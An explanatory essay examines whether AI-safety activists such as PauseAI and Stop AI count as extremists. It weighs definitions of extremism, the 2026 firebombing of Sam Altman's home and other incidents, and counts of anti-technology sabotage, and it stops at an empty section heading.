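# Are AI-Safety Activists Extremists? The Label, the Evidence on Violence and the Activists' Response

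## The movement, the accusation and the terms in dispute

AI-safety activists campaign publicly to slow, pause or stop the development of advanced AI because they think it could cause a catastrophe, which for many of them includes human extinction. People with this worry used to work mostly as government advisers, in think tanks or in research jobs alongside the AI companies. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they were cautious about campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. Organised street protest began in 2023 and is still small.

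Since 2025, some commentators have called the protesters extremists, and the term "anti-tech extremism" has begun to appear in police documents. The accusation became more common in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Whether it is fair depends partly on how much violence there has been and partly on what "extremist" means, which people who use the word disagree about.

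### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. The name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

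PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to "frontier" development, meaning work on the most capable general systems, until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In its detailed proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and for an agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve large training runs and deployments. Narrow systems, such as software that finds cancer in scans, would stay legal. PauseAI adds that making frontier systems safe may be impossible, and that in that case nobody should ever train them, which goes further than the word "pause" suggests. The 2024 text set its threshold at GPT-4, a model from 2023. PauseAI (2025) reworded the headline demand as a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems".

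PauseAI's tactics are lawful, and its code of conduct has protesters pledge to stay non-violent and obey the law. The group is also willing to use AI, and its volunteers translate its website with AI models. Its British branch marched in London on the weekend of 21 November 2026. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds of marchers, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far.

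PauseAI US is a separate organisation run from Berkeley by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It also seeks a pause and refuses to break the law. At the time of the attack on Altman's home, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

Stop AI came out of a quarrel over that refusal. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded it in 2024. The group wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans, explicitly including by shutting down OpenAI. It favours civil disobedience like that of British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Stop AI*. In April 2026 the group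 wrote on X that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leadership was deeply committed to non-violence. It had five co-leaders by then, according to Goldman.

Irreplaceable, one of several newer groups, was founded by climate activists, civil-rights leaders and heads of national labour unions and launched in August 2026. Its three aims are "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", the last of which means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Its *Our Plan* sets a timetable for ordinary politics: recruit in 2026, build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in the 2028 election, and have binding federal rules in force by January 2030. On 20 October it organised a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that day. Stop the AI Race,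 a smaller group that joined the walkout, had drawn about as many to a rally outside a software conference a month earlier (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

In Britain, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 5 December. According to Mills, the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull The Plug is a borderline case for this list. In *About Us*, the group rejects the label "anti-AI" and asks for citizens' assemblies with binding powers over how Britain uses the technology. The call for its *Let People Control AI* march focused far more on surveillance, copyright and the environment than on extinction.

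### Other opponents of AI, and Lubrano's distinction

Most people who object to AI are not AI-safety activists in this sense. Residents who oppose a data centre usually object to its effect on their water, electricity bills or view. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described artists organising over copyright and creative control, and workers have organised over jobs. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* covers such people alongside Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. An illustrator whose work an AI company has scraped may also want that company regulated, even if they think Rehman's fear is absurd.

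In practice these groups overlap. Protesters at the October walkout carried signs about water. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI as a signatory next to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. A count of "anti-AI" protests or incidents will therefore include several different groups, and damage to a construction site by an angry neighbour is poor evidence about people who lobby for a treaty.

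Anarchist saboteurs are a separate group. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines*, has traced violent anti-technology currents in insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for GNET, a research network on extremism, summarises their shared idea that technology forms a single "mega-machine" whose parts all support one another, so the whole must be brought down. The idea descends from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombing campaign in the United States ran from 1978 to 1995. Someone who holds this view would not be satisfied by an inspection agency, because regulation would leave the technology in place.

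Lubrano told Goldman that people who want to eradicate technology by violence are clearly distinct from people who want regulation or a pause, but that the two groups are "easy to conflate". He and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, repeated the warning at a Washington event covered in The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). Veilleux-Lepage added that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists.

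Lubrano uses "anti-technology extremism" to mean the use of violence to eradicate technology. That excludes a movement the Lowy Institute describes, Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system but by legal and non-violent means. Read strictly, the term also excludes someone who attacks an AI executive but does not object to other technology. GNET's definition is broader and includes people who would destroy one type of technology, such as AI, as well as targeted violence by people worried about AI. The broader definition is probably more useful to an investigator, but it brings Stop AI's aim, a permanent ban on one kind of AI, much closer to the extremist one, so that only the group's refusal of violence distinguishes the two.

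### Two accusations

The weak form of the accusation concerns rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and author of the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Of Elmore she said, "She's never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom."

The strong form of the accusation, that the groups themselves are extremist or violent, appears more often as a label than as an argument. Worrall (2026), in *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence*, a post on a blog known for its opposition to climate policy, used the headline phrase "Human Extinction Radicals". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the social network X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, including "doomer cult". He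 concluded that accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House were trying to merge the idea that AI needs regulation with the idea of extremism. He chose accounts because they promoted these attacks, so his collection cannot show how common the label is among the public.

The weak and strong forms of the accusation need different evidence. The weak form is a claim about the groups' effect on listeners, so it could be true even of a group whose members have never broken the law. The strong form is about what the groups believe, plan and do. If an attacker turns out to have posted on a group's public forum, that may be relevant to the weak form, but it is little evidence for the strong form unless the group encouraged him.

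### What the words mean

A *radical view* calls for change at the root of an institution or lies far from prevailing opinion. Holding one does not imply using any particular method. Belief in extinction risk is a weaker sign of radicalism than it sounds, because people inside the AI companies share it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The activists differ more in the remedy they propose, though that too has reached Congress. The same page links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

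*Extremism* has no settled definition. In its 2011 Prevent strategy, the British government defined it as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values", including democracy and the rule of law. In March 2024 ministers adopted a narrower definition, "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn parliamentary democracy, or make it easier for others to do so. The scholar J. M. Berger, in *Extremism* (2018), defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid, a historian of terrorism, distinguishes extremists, who he says are never democrats, from radicals, who may be.

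Whether a peaceful activist counts as an extremist depends on which of these definitions is used. Someone who openly breaks a trespass law could be "actively opposing" the rule of law under the 2011 text, but has no ideology of hatred, so the 2024 text would not cover them. Under Berger's definition, the answer would depend on whether an activist regards AI developers as an enemy to be harmed or as people to be persuaded and regulated. Schmid's definition is hard to apply to groups that keep asking for citizens' assemblies and federal legislation.

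*Violent extremism* means using, threatening or promoting violence for a political or ideological aim. The FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security use a similar definition, centered on unlawful acts of force or violence. They add that political activism, strong rhetoric and even a general philosophical embrace of violent tactics may not qualify and may be constitutionally protected.

*Terrorism* is narrower still, at least in the United States. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes "dangerous to human life" that appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population or to influence a government. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also covers serious damage to property if the perpetrator intends to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and to influence a government or intimidate the public.

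That difference matters for *sabotage*, the deliberate damage of property or infrastructure. Some definitions count it as violence, while others reserve that word for harm to people. *Civil disobedience* means openly and non-violently breaking a law to press for change, with a willingness to accept arrest. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which gives the standard philosophical account, describes it as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice.

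### Four cases

Four acts show where the definitions part. The entries below follow the plain wording of each text.

| Act | US definition of domestic terrorism | UK Terrorism Act 2000 | UK extremism, 2011 text | UK extremism, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike | No | No | No | No |
| Blocking an office door | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Burning an empty building site | Only if the fire endangers life | Yes, given serious damage and the required motive | Yes, if done for a cause | Depends on the ideology |
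| Calling for a treaty that states would enforce by force | No | No | No | Very unlikely |

Reichstadter staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He put only himself at physical risk, and a definition of extremism that covered his strike would also cover the suffragettes' hunger strikes in prison. A critic can still call it moral blackmail, since he was trying to make the company answerable for his health.

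Blocking a door is harder to classify than the table suggests. Before Stop AI's sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, one of its organisers wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the group refuses to work with anyone who has violent plans. The post quotes Stop AI's press release, which claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping the research would take many communities acting together. This is fairly close to Rawls's account of civil disobedience, in which the protester tries to change the majority's mind. The barricades described in the press release would stop the research whether or not the majority had been persuaded. Blocking the door is non-violent and a minor offence in either case, but critics who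 find it coercive have a point, which the phrase "civil disobedience" can hide.

Official definitions conflict over arson at an empty building site. The same fire can be terrorism in Britain but only arson in the United States, unless prosecutors show that it endangered firefighters or neighbours. A second US provision, which courts use to lengthen sentences, covers arson of commercial property only if the arsonist meant to influence or punish a government, so it might not apply to someone who only wanted to bankrupt an AI developer. The FBI classes arson as a property crime in its crime statistics. Any count of "violence" against AI companies will depend on whether it includes arson, so fires at empty sites should be counted separately from attacks on people.

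Critics of the activists most often cite the proposed treaty on AI. Several proposals would ban large training runs and create an international body to enforce the ban. They include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and Scher's plan in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), which borrows from arms control. PauseAI's list of checks covers chip tracking, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. These proposals raise the question of what to do if a country refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered in *Time* in March 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

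People could die in such a strike, so it would be odd to call the proposal pacifist. But it concerns what governments should do, openly and under an agreement, and the American definition of violent extremism requires *unlawful* force. Politicians who favour bombing another country's nuclear plants may be reckless or wrong, but they are not usually called violent extremists. Critics can fairly reply that a reader who accepts that a data centre is worth an airstrike may attack one without waiting for a government to act. This is the weak accusation again, and it needs evidence about readers to support it.

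## Attacks and threats against AI companies, case by case

The attack that made the extremist label common took place in San Francisco in the early hours of 10 April 2026. It is far better documented than the other cases because prosecutors have published their allegations, two activist groups have described their contact with the accused man, and a podcast had interviewed him less than three months earlier. Several of the other cases have little or nothing to do with AI safety.

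### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent (Villalobos, 2026), is the main account of the night. At about 3:37 a.m. a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, at the scene. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama appeared to be the man in the camera footage from both places.

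He was carrying a three-part document. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. He also wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to "advocate for others to kill". The second part concerned "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos believed he had emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

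If Moreno-Gama wrote this, the attack was fairly clearly motivated by the same fears about AI that AI-safety activists have. PauseAI and Stop AI both reject his alleged remedy, which was to kill executives and encourage others to do the same.

The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state charges. Eight concern the house, including two of attempted murder, and three concern the headquarters. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which the federal statute includes in its definition of the word. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the property charge carries five to twenty years in prison and the firearm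 charge up to ten.

None of the thirteen counts is a terrorism charge. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for Northern California, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The threats in the complaint are against companies and their investors, so prosecutors would need other evidence of either aim.

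The two sides disagree mainly about his intent and state of mind. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that at the bail hearing in May, a prosecutor said the defendant had planned for weeks and had wanted to kill the people in the house, or to flush them out and kill them as they left. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has called the incident a "property crime, at best". She told the judge that he was a community-college student with a pizzeria job and no criminal record, and that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill but called it "extraordinary" to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently", and kept him in custody.

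In April, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins dismissed the mental-health explanation. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her describing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". By July, the court had heard that the defendant's diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. Ward told reporters that the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not pursuing diversion for now.

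These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person can plan a journey for weeks and still be psychotic, and a psychotic person's fears often draw on what they have read or heard. A diagnosis would matter for how responsible he was and for how much his behaviour reveals about other people with the same beliefs, most of whom are not psychotic.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that on 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. A preliminary hearing determines whether the prosecution has enough evidence to go to trial. The federal charges were also still pending in July, so no court had yet tried any of the allegations.

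It is also unclear whether he acted alone. PauseAI's statement after the attack called him "a lone individual". Two months later, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), which drew on records obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. She had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of his plans could have made it. Maxwell also reported that a housekeeper found a gun in his hotel room two days after the attack, which fits the prosecutors' allegation that he had brought one from Texas.

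### His traces on the groups' forums

Moreno-Gama had used the public forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there, none containing an explicit call to violence. Moderators flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him. The group also says he held no role in it, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that Discord then banned him too.

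Goldman quotes one of his posts on the server, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The post sounds like a threat after the attack, but at the time, on the server of a group that organises protests and petitions, readers could easily have taken it for impatience with people who only talk.

PauseAI has an obvious interest in making its connection to the suspect look weak. It also made the awkward admission that a moderator had begun deleting his messages. The group says this is its normal procedure for a banned user, and that it stopped the moderator once it realised investigators might want the messages. On the other hand, police can check how often he posted and whether he had a role, and a false statement would have damaged PauseAI more than the true one. The published charges do not mention the group. However, Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam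 Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that PauseAI confirmed he was still posting in the weeks before the attack.

His contact with Stop AI was shorter and took place several months before the attack. By the group's account, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. He was using the name "Butlerian Jihad", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Reporters from Longview, the company behind the AI podcast *The Last Invention*, saw the question at the time, but the claim that he then stopped posting rests only on Stop AI's account.

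One of the reporters asked him in a private message what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. This is the most incriminating remark anyone has published from before the attack. Moderators at PauseAI and Stop AI had no way to see it because he sent it privately to a journalist.

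He then gave Longview an interview, recorded in late January, in which he sounded more cautious. The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect called for 'Luigi'ing some tech CEOs' months before attack* (2026) quotes him as saying that violence was "not practical" and "not worth it". He also said people had to exhaust peaceful means before even considering it. When the host asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person's death would not make much difference.

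His lawyer has since told the court that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures (Newsday, 2026). That is true of parts of the interview, but most of his objections to violence were that it would not work or that it was too early. He said that he disagreed with what Mangione had done, then added that many people had been able to excuse it, which he found "interesting". Someone who rejects violence only because he thinks it is ineffective may change his mind if he comes to believe that it would work, or that time has run out.

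He also told Longview that he had followed politics online since before his teens, first as a viewer of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later as a supporter of Bernie Sanders. He then found the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence. He began to worry because he thought their critics had no good answers. Yudkowsky, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack, while some anonymous users on X and Reddit cheered it.

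Some commentators online called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". Whether that is fair depends on what "activist" means. A *member* has joined an organisation, which can train him, give him tasks and expel him. A *forum user* has an account on a forum that anyone can join. A *reader* has read someone's books or watched their videos, usually without the author knowing that he exists. A *stranger* shares at most an opinion with the movement.

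Moreno-Gama used the forums of two groups and read or watched the work of several writers. Nothing in the published record shows that he was a member of either group. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding", and that the server he used is separate from the channels where her organisation plans its work. His case is therefore some evidence about how well the forums' moderators handle talk of violence and how the writers' arguments can affect their audience, but weak evidence about what the groups teach the volunteers they train.

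### The gunfire two days later

At about 1:40 a.m. on 12 April, a car stopped near Altman's property and someone fired a shot from the passenger window, according to a *San Francisco Standard* report cited by Fox News (2026). Police traced the car, arrested two people aged 25 and 23, and seized three guns. Nobody was hurt.

The Washington Examiner's headline, *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack*, presents this as a second attack on Altman. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) opens the same way, but adds that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman.

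No AI motive was established. Police booked the two for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly. Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate and more serious crime in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no sign that anyone had targeted his home. The company's denial is somewhat credible because it had good reason to take a second attack seriously two days after the first. Unless a later court record contradicts the denial, the shot should not be counted as anti-AI violence.

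### The shooting in Indianapolis

A few days before the firebombing, on about 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson had supported a data centre approved in his district. Neither Duffy nor Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in mid-April, named a suspect or reported any link to an activist group.

The note makes a clear demand but gives no reason for it. Its three words could reflect any of the usual local objections to data centres, or a fear of human extinction, though nothing published suggests the latter. The case is evidence that disputes over data centres can turn violent, but so far it is not evidence about people who campaign for an AI pause.

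The Indianapolis shooting arguably fits the American definition of domestic terrorism better than the firebombing does. The shooter endangered life, and the target was an elected official who had taken a side in a public decision. If the shooter wanted to frighten Gibson or his colleagues into changing their votes, that would be an attempt to influence a government by intimidation. Prosecutors would find it harder to argue this about an attack on a chief executive.

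### Threats to company staff

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. A political threat counts as violent extremism even if nobody carries it out, but threats are harder to attribute than attacks. The same message could come from an angry customer, a worker who blames AI for losing his job or someone who fears extinction, and nobody can tell which unless the police identify the sender. A total count of threats would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous any one movement is, though it would fairly reflect what employees have to live with.

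### The Zizians

Writers on violence and AI safety often mention the Zizians, outsiders' name for a small circle around the blogger Jack LaSota, known online as Ziz. Several of them came from the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members are interested in better reasoning and, in many cases, the dangers of AI. The circle's ideas combined AI with militant veganism and unusual theories about the mind.

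Investigators have linked people in or near the circle to four killings:

- Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of one of LaSota's associates, at their home in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022.
- Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, had been trying to evict tenants from the circle over unpaid rent. Some of them allegedly attacked him with a sword in November 2022. In January 2025, before he could testify against them, someone stabbed him to death, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder.
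- David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont three days after Lind's death. Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut with murdering him and said in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty.

None of the four victims worked on AI, and none of the motives that prosecutors had put forward by then concerned it. The killings are connected to AI only through the circle's history. Some members had worried about AI, and in November 2019 police arrested four of them, including LaSota, at a protest in Sonoma County against a rationalist organisation. They were protesting against people close to AI-safety research, not the companies building AI. The killings may help explain how a small, isolated circle with intense beliefs can turn violent, but they are not evidence of violence aimed at stopping AI.

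### The incidents side by side

The table gives the dated incidents in order. The legal position is the latest one reported, with its date.

| Date | Act and harm | Legal position | Apparent motive | Tie to an activist group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Jan 2025 | Four killings linked to the Zizians | Murder charges over two of the deaths (Aug 2025) | Rent dispute and silencing a witness (Lind); traffic stop (Maland); unclear (the Zajkos) | None known |
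| Nov 2025 | Sam Kirchner allegedly threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices; staff sheltered in place | Missing (Apr 2026) | Not established; he opposed AGI | Co-founder of Stop AI, which says it removed him in 2025 |
| About 6 Apr 2026 | 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home; no injury reported | No suspect named (mid-Apr 2026) | Opposition to data centres | None known |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home, then threats at OpenAI; gate damaged, no injuries | Not guilty plea; 11 state and 2 federal counts pending (July 2026) | Fear of extinction from AI, according to the alleged document | Used the public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI |
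| 12 Apr 2026 | Shot fired near Altman's home; no injuries | Two people booked for negligent discharge (Apr 2026) | None established | None known |

The table lists five incidents and four deaths. All four deaths are linked to the Zizians, and none has a known connection to stopping AI. Two attacks, in Indianapolis and San Francisco, and one alleged threat had an apparent anti-AI motive. Fear of extinction is a documented motive only in the San Francisco case, which is still an accusation.

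Kirchner's case involved no casualties, but it deserves attention because he is the only person in the table who helped to run an activist group. An alleged threat by a co-founder is more relevant to the strong form of the accusation, that the groups themselves are violent, than a firebombing by someone who had posted on a forum.

### What case records can establish

If a court finds that Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege, for the reasons in the document, then at least one person has attempted murder out of fear that AI would cause human extinction. That one case would disprove the claim that this could never happen, however many peaceful marches activists hold.

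Case records are a poor guide to how often fear of AI leads to violence. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many people share the fear and hurt nobody, and police do not open files on them. Working backwards from an attack also makes ordinary remarks look like warnings. Investigators and reporters who went through Moreno-Gama's history were bound to notice "it's time to actually act", but nearly everyone who posts such messages on activist forums presumably never turns violent. Longview asked Moreno-Gama whether many others wanted to see violence against AI's creators. He guessed that some might feel that way but that "not too many people would do it".

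The cause of the attack is even harder to establish. Yudkowsky's writing, a developing psychosis and Mangione's fame all appear in the record, but there is no evidence there to separate their effects. If prosecutors are right that Moreno-Gama had been planning the firebombing for weeks, he could not have got the idea from *The New Yorker*'s long, critical investigation of Altman, which was published only days before the attack.

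Both sides have drawn causal conclusions that the case cannot support. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who blames apocalyptic rhetoric, told Goldman that the warning signs had been there all along. To show that the rhetoric caused the attack, she would need some reason to think that Moreno-Gama would have harmed nobody without it, but a young man in a mental-health crisis might have chosen another target. PauseAI argued in its statement that peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. This may be true in general, but the case is a poor example of it, because Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful movement for about two years and allegedly attacked anyway.

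Stop AI's firm "yes" is just as hard to interpret. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, as intended. But it may also have sent him away from people who shared his fear but rejected his conclusion, and who were therefore best placed to argue with him.

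## How often opposition to a technology turns violent

Measuring how often a movement turns violent requires a count of attacks and a count of the people or protests that could have produced them. For opposition to AI, both counts are poor. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) found that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism. General databases list many of the attacks under "left-wing", "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and omit others altogether. Even Kaczynski often appears as an environmentalist, according to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026).

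The existing partial counts cover European anarchists, American animal-rights arsonists, anti-Trump marches and data-centre demonstrations, but none covers AI-safety activists separately. They still give a rough idea of how violent other movements have been and how much the answer depends on the definition.

### Sabotage of technology since 2011

The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, has carried out at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and similar targets since 2011, by Lubrano's count. That is about one a year, but some caused major damage. In 2024 the network stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days, which Tesla said cost it several hundred million euros. In January 2026 it claimed responsibility for an attack that left 45,000 Berlin homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity, citing the power consumption of AI data centres as one reason.

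Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network active in Latin America, has claimed 48 attacks since 2011. They include the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico that year and a parcel bomb sent in 2017 to the home of the head of Codelco, a Chilean copper company. The network seems to have become less active since then. Its total is not comparable with the Vulkangruppe's, because Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks to the Vulkangruppe, whereas the network itself claimed the 48, and a group that wants to frighten people has a reason to exaggerate.

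In spring 2025, anarchist blogs circulated a call titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla", and attackers struck dealerships in several European cities, including Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. Lubrano doesn't give a total number of attacks, and a total would be hard to interpret because protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government were widespread at the time. Someone who burned a Tesla that spring may have objected to surveillance, to the car industry's environmental claims or only to Musk.

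Saboteurs in France and Italy have attacked AI and research sites more directly. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, outside Paris, and accused the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. On 7 April 2026, three days before the attack on Altman's home, arsonists attacked the site of a new technology centre in Pisa and electrical facilities around Bourges that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the link between technology and war.

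AI appears in these statements mainly as a tool of police and armies or as a consumer of energy. Some anarchists do write about human extinction, though. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) analyses an issue of the anarchist zine *325* whose contributors expect humans either to die out or to merge with machines. The contributors regard technological civilisation as beyond reform and want to hasten its collapse.

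Attacks on mobile-phone masts are a borderline case of anti-technology extremism. Lubrano discusses attacks on 5G networks in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands alongside far-right violence. In Britain, the trade body Mobile UK had counted 77 arson attacks on masts by early May 2020, after a false rumour that 5G signals spread the coronavirus. Many of the masts carried no 5G equipment. The arsonists presumably didn't reject technology as a whole, so they hardly fit Lubrano's definition, but they do fit GNET's broader one, which includes attacks on a single technology.

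### Europol's yearly shares

Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes a yearly count of the terrorist attacks that member states report to it. It adds together completed, failed and foiled attacks. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) attributed 21 of the 58 attacks in 2024, or 36%, to left-wing and anarchist terrorism. For 2025, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026) put the figure at 12 of 45, or 27%. (Lubrano quotes 36% for 2025, 26% for 2024 and 46% for 2023, but he appears to have labelled the shares by the year of the report instead of the year of the attacks.)

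These shares are a poor guide to trends, because a share can rise while the number of attacks falls. Defence24's *Europol and the New Terrorism Algorithm* gives an EU total of 120 attacks for 2023. If the 26% share is for that year, about 31 of them were left-wing or anarchist. The share then rose by ten percentage points in 2024 while the number fell by about a third, because other kinds of attack fell faster.

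They are an even poorer guide to anti-technology violence. Italy accounted for 18 of the 21 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2024, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. In 2025, 11 of the 12 attacks were in Italy and one was in Greece, with none in France or Germany. Yet that year saboteurs cut power to about 160,000 homes during the Cannes film festival, set fire to pylons supplying a technology park in Berlin, and burned the site at Meudon. An anarchist cell also claimed an arson attack on a Berlin microchip supplier, which it described as "stopping the heart of the mega-machine".

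France and Germany may have classed these attacks as ordinary crime or as extremism short of terrorism, or Europol may have counted some of them among the four attacks it listed as "other" or unspecified. Either way, Europol's left-wing and anarchist total omits some of the year's most damaging anti-technology sabotage and probably includes Italian attacks unrelated to technology.

Europol recorded no victims of left-wing or anarchist terrorism in 2025, because the attackers mostly targeted buildings and vehicles. Jihadist attacks that year killed five people and injured 81.

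### Environmental and animal-rights crime in the United States

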